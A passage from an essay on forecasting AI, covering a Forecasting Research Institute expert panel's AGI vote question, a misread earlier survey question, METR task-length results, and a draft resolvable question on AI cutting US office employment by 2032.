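A late transformation could cause a more serious error of this kind. If world output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2041 and then by 30% a year for three years, it will be 3.6 times its 2024 level when the bet ends. Caplan would still win, even though growth would have been explosive by Davidson's standard for three years.

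### When a panel decides

Statistics can't settle some claims about AI, so in April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the panel's own future judgement. Members gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report describes the question more loosely, as the first year in which AI outperforms the best humans on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This wording sets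 a higher standard for each task but does not require success in every occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, because the 50% figure assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance moves the date when the probability passes 50% back by about seven years, to around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

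The experts' date is also 16 years later than Alexander's median of 2034. Some of that gap may come from their different definitions of AGI. Alexander's allows an AI to fail at a tenth of knowledge-work jobs, while the panel's requires it to beat most professionals in all of them. An AI that could do every such job except, say, negotiating treaties could meet his definition but not the panel's.

A vote is a reasonable way to settle such a question, because experts can combine whatever evidence exists, and testing an AI against strong professionals in hundreds of occupations would be extremely expensive. But forecasters then have to predict what the voters will believe as well as what AI will do. Members might apply "every" strictly or overlook a few exceptions. The institute has planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, so it is also unclear who would vote in 2050.

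The panel's question is about capability, so the answer could be "yes" even if little has changed. A system that costs five times as much as a human worker could count as AGI, but few firms would replace their staff with it.

### A mistake in an earlier question

The institute misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question that relied on a vote. In its first wave, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked members what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute's report presented these expected vote shares as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios.

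The experts were forecasting the share of the panel that would choose each scenario, which is very different from giving each scenario's probability. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that a majority will choose the moderate one. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23% for the rapid scenario, but the first is sure that it will lose the vote.

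The report also left out the words "best matched". If AI progress stopped tomorrow, most of the panel would have to choose the slow scenario, even if AI never did some of the things that scenario describes.

A reader raised the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal discussed it with the institute. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal then published a full explanation of the error. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

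The institute doesn't need votes when a suitable published measurement exists. In the same 2026 wave, it asked about tests by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected the best system to succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. This gave forecasters some feedback within weeks, but only on what AI can do, not on how it changes society.

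### Writing a better question

The vague claim that "AI is about to wipe out office work" recurs in the argument between deBoer and Alexander. The draft below turns it into the question "Will AI have greatly reduced American office employment by 2032?" Each rule in the table deals with a problem in the bets and questions above.

| Part | Rule | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The number of Americans employed in management, professional, sales and office occupations, which is now about 100 million | One small occupation could decide the result. |
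| Threshold | At least 20% below the average for 2025 | Ordinary changes could count as a transformation. |
| Date | The average for the whole of 2032 | A brief spike or recovery could decide the result. |
| Data source | The household survey of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as published on 1 April 2033, with earlier figures adjusted for any change in categories | People could choose between different releases, or jobs could disappear through reclassification. |
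| Other causes | Real GDP is higher in 2032 than in 2025, and employment in all other occupations has fallen by less than 5%. | A pandemic, war or depression could count as an effect of AI. |
| Disputes | Each side names one judge, and those two choose a third. None of them may have money on the result. They rule by majority within 60 days. | One side would judge its own case, or nobody would. |

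The threshold equals a fall of about 3.1% a year for seven years, or roughly 20 million jobs. Even the recession that began in 2007 caused a much smaller fall, but the threshold is still far less extreme than deBoer's limits. The draft can use a lower threshold because it excludes most disasters directly. If a war destroyed a fifth of office jobs, it would probably also reduce GDP or employment in other occupations, and the answer would be no.

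The rule about other causes would still allow some mistakes. For example, American firms might move 20 million office jobs to India while output at home kept rising. The judges therefore also need an instruction to answer no if they conclude that AI caused less than half of the fall in employment. This brings back some of the uncertainty of Caplan's bet, but the judges would have only one issue to decide, and only if the employment figures had already met the other rules.

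The question also needs a rule for missing data. If the bureau stops publishing the survey, the judges should use its official replacement, or cancel the question if there is none. Someone who expects AI to destroy the government or kill most people could not win under this rule. A separate question about those outcomes would be better than a clause like Karnofsky's, under which a boom and a collapse give the same answer.

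A single date and threshold can still give a misleading result. If office employment fell by 19%, the answer would be no, and if AI eliminated half of these jobs in 2034, the question would have closed two years too early. Forecasters can reduce both problems by giving probabilities for falls of 10%, 20% and 40% by 2029, 2032 and 2036. Alexander might then give a low probability for 2029 and a much higher one for 2036, and deBoer could not accuse him of changing the date after hearing the terms.

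The draft question also wouldn't count a fall in pay. If office workers accepted much lower wages, firms might keep most of them, and the answer would be no even though their living standards had fallen sharply. A companion question could ask whether their real median pay will be at least 20% lower in 2032 than in 2025. Anyone who thinks AI will hurt office workers, but isn't sure how, could then give a probability that the answer to at least one of the two questions will be yes.
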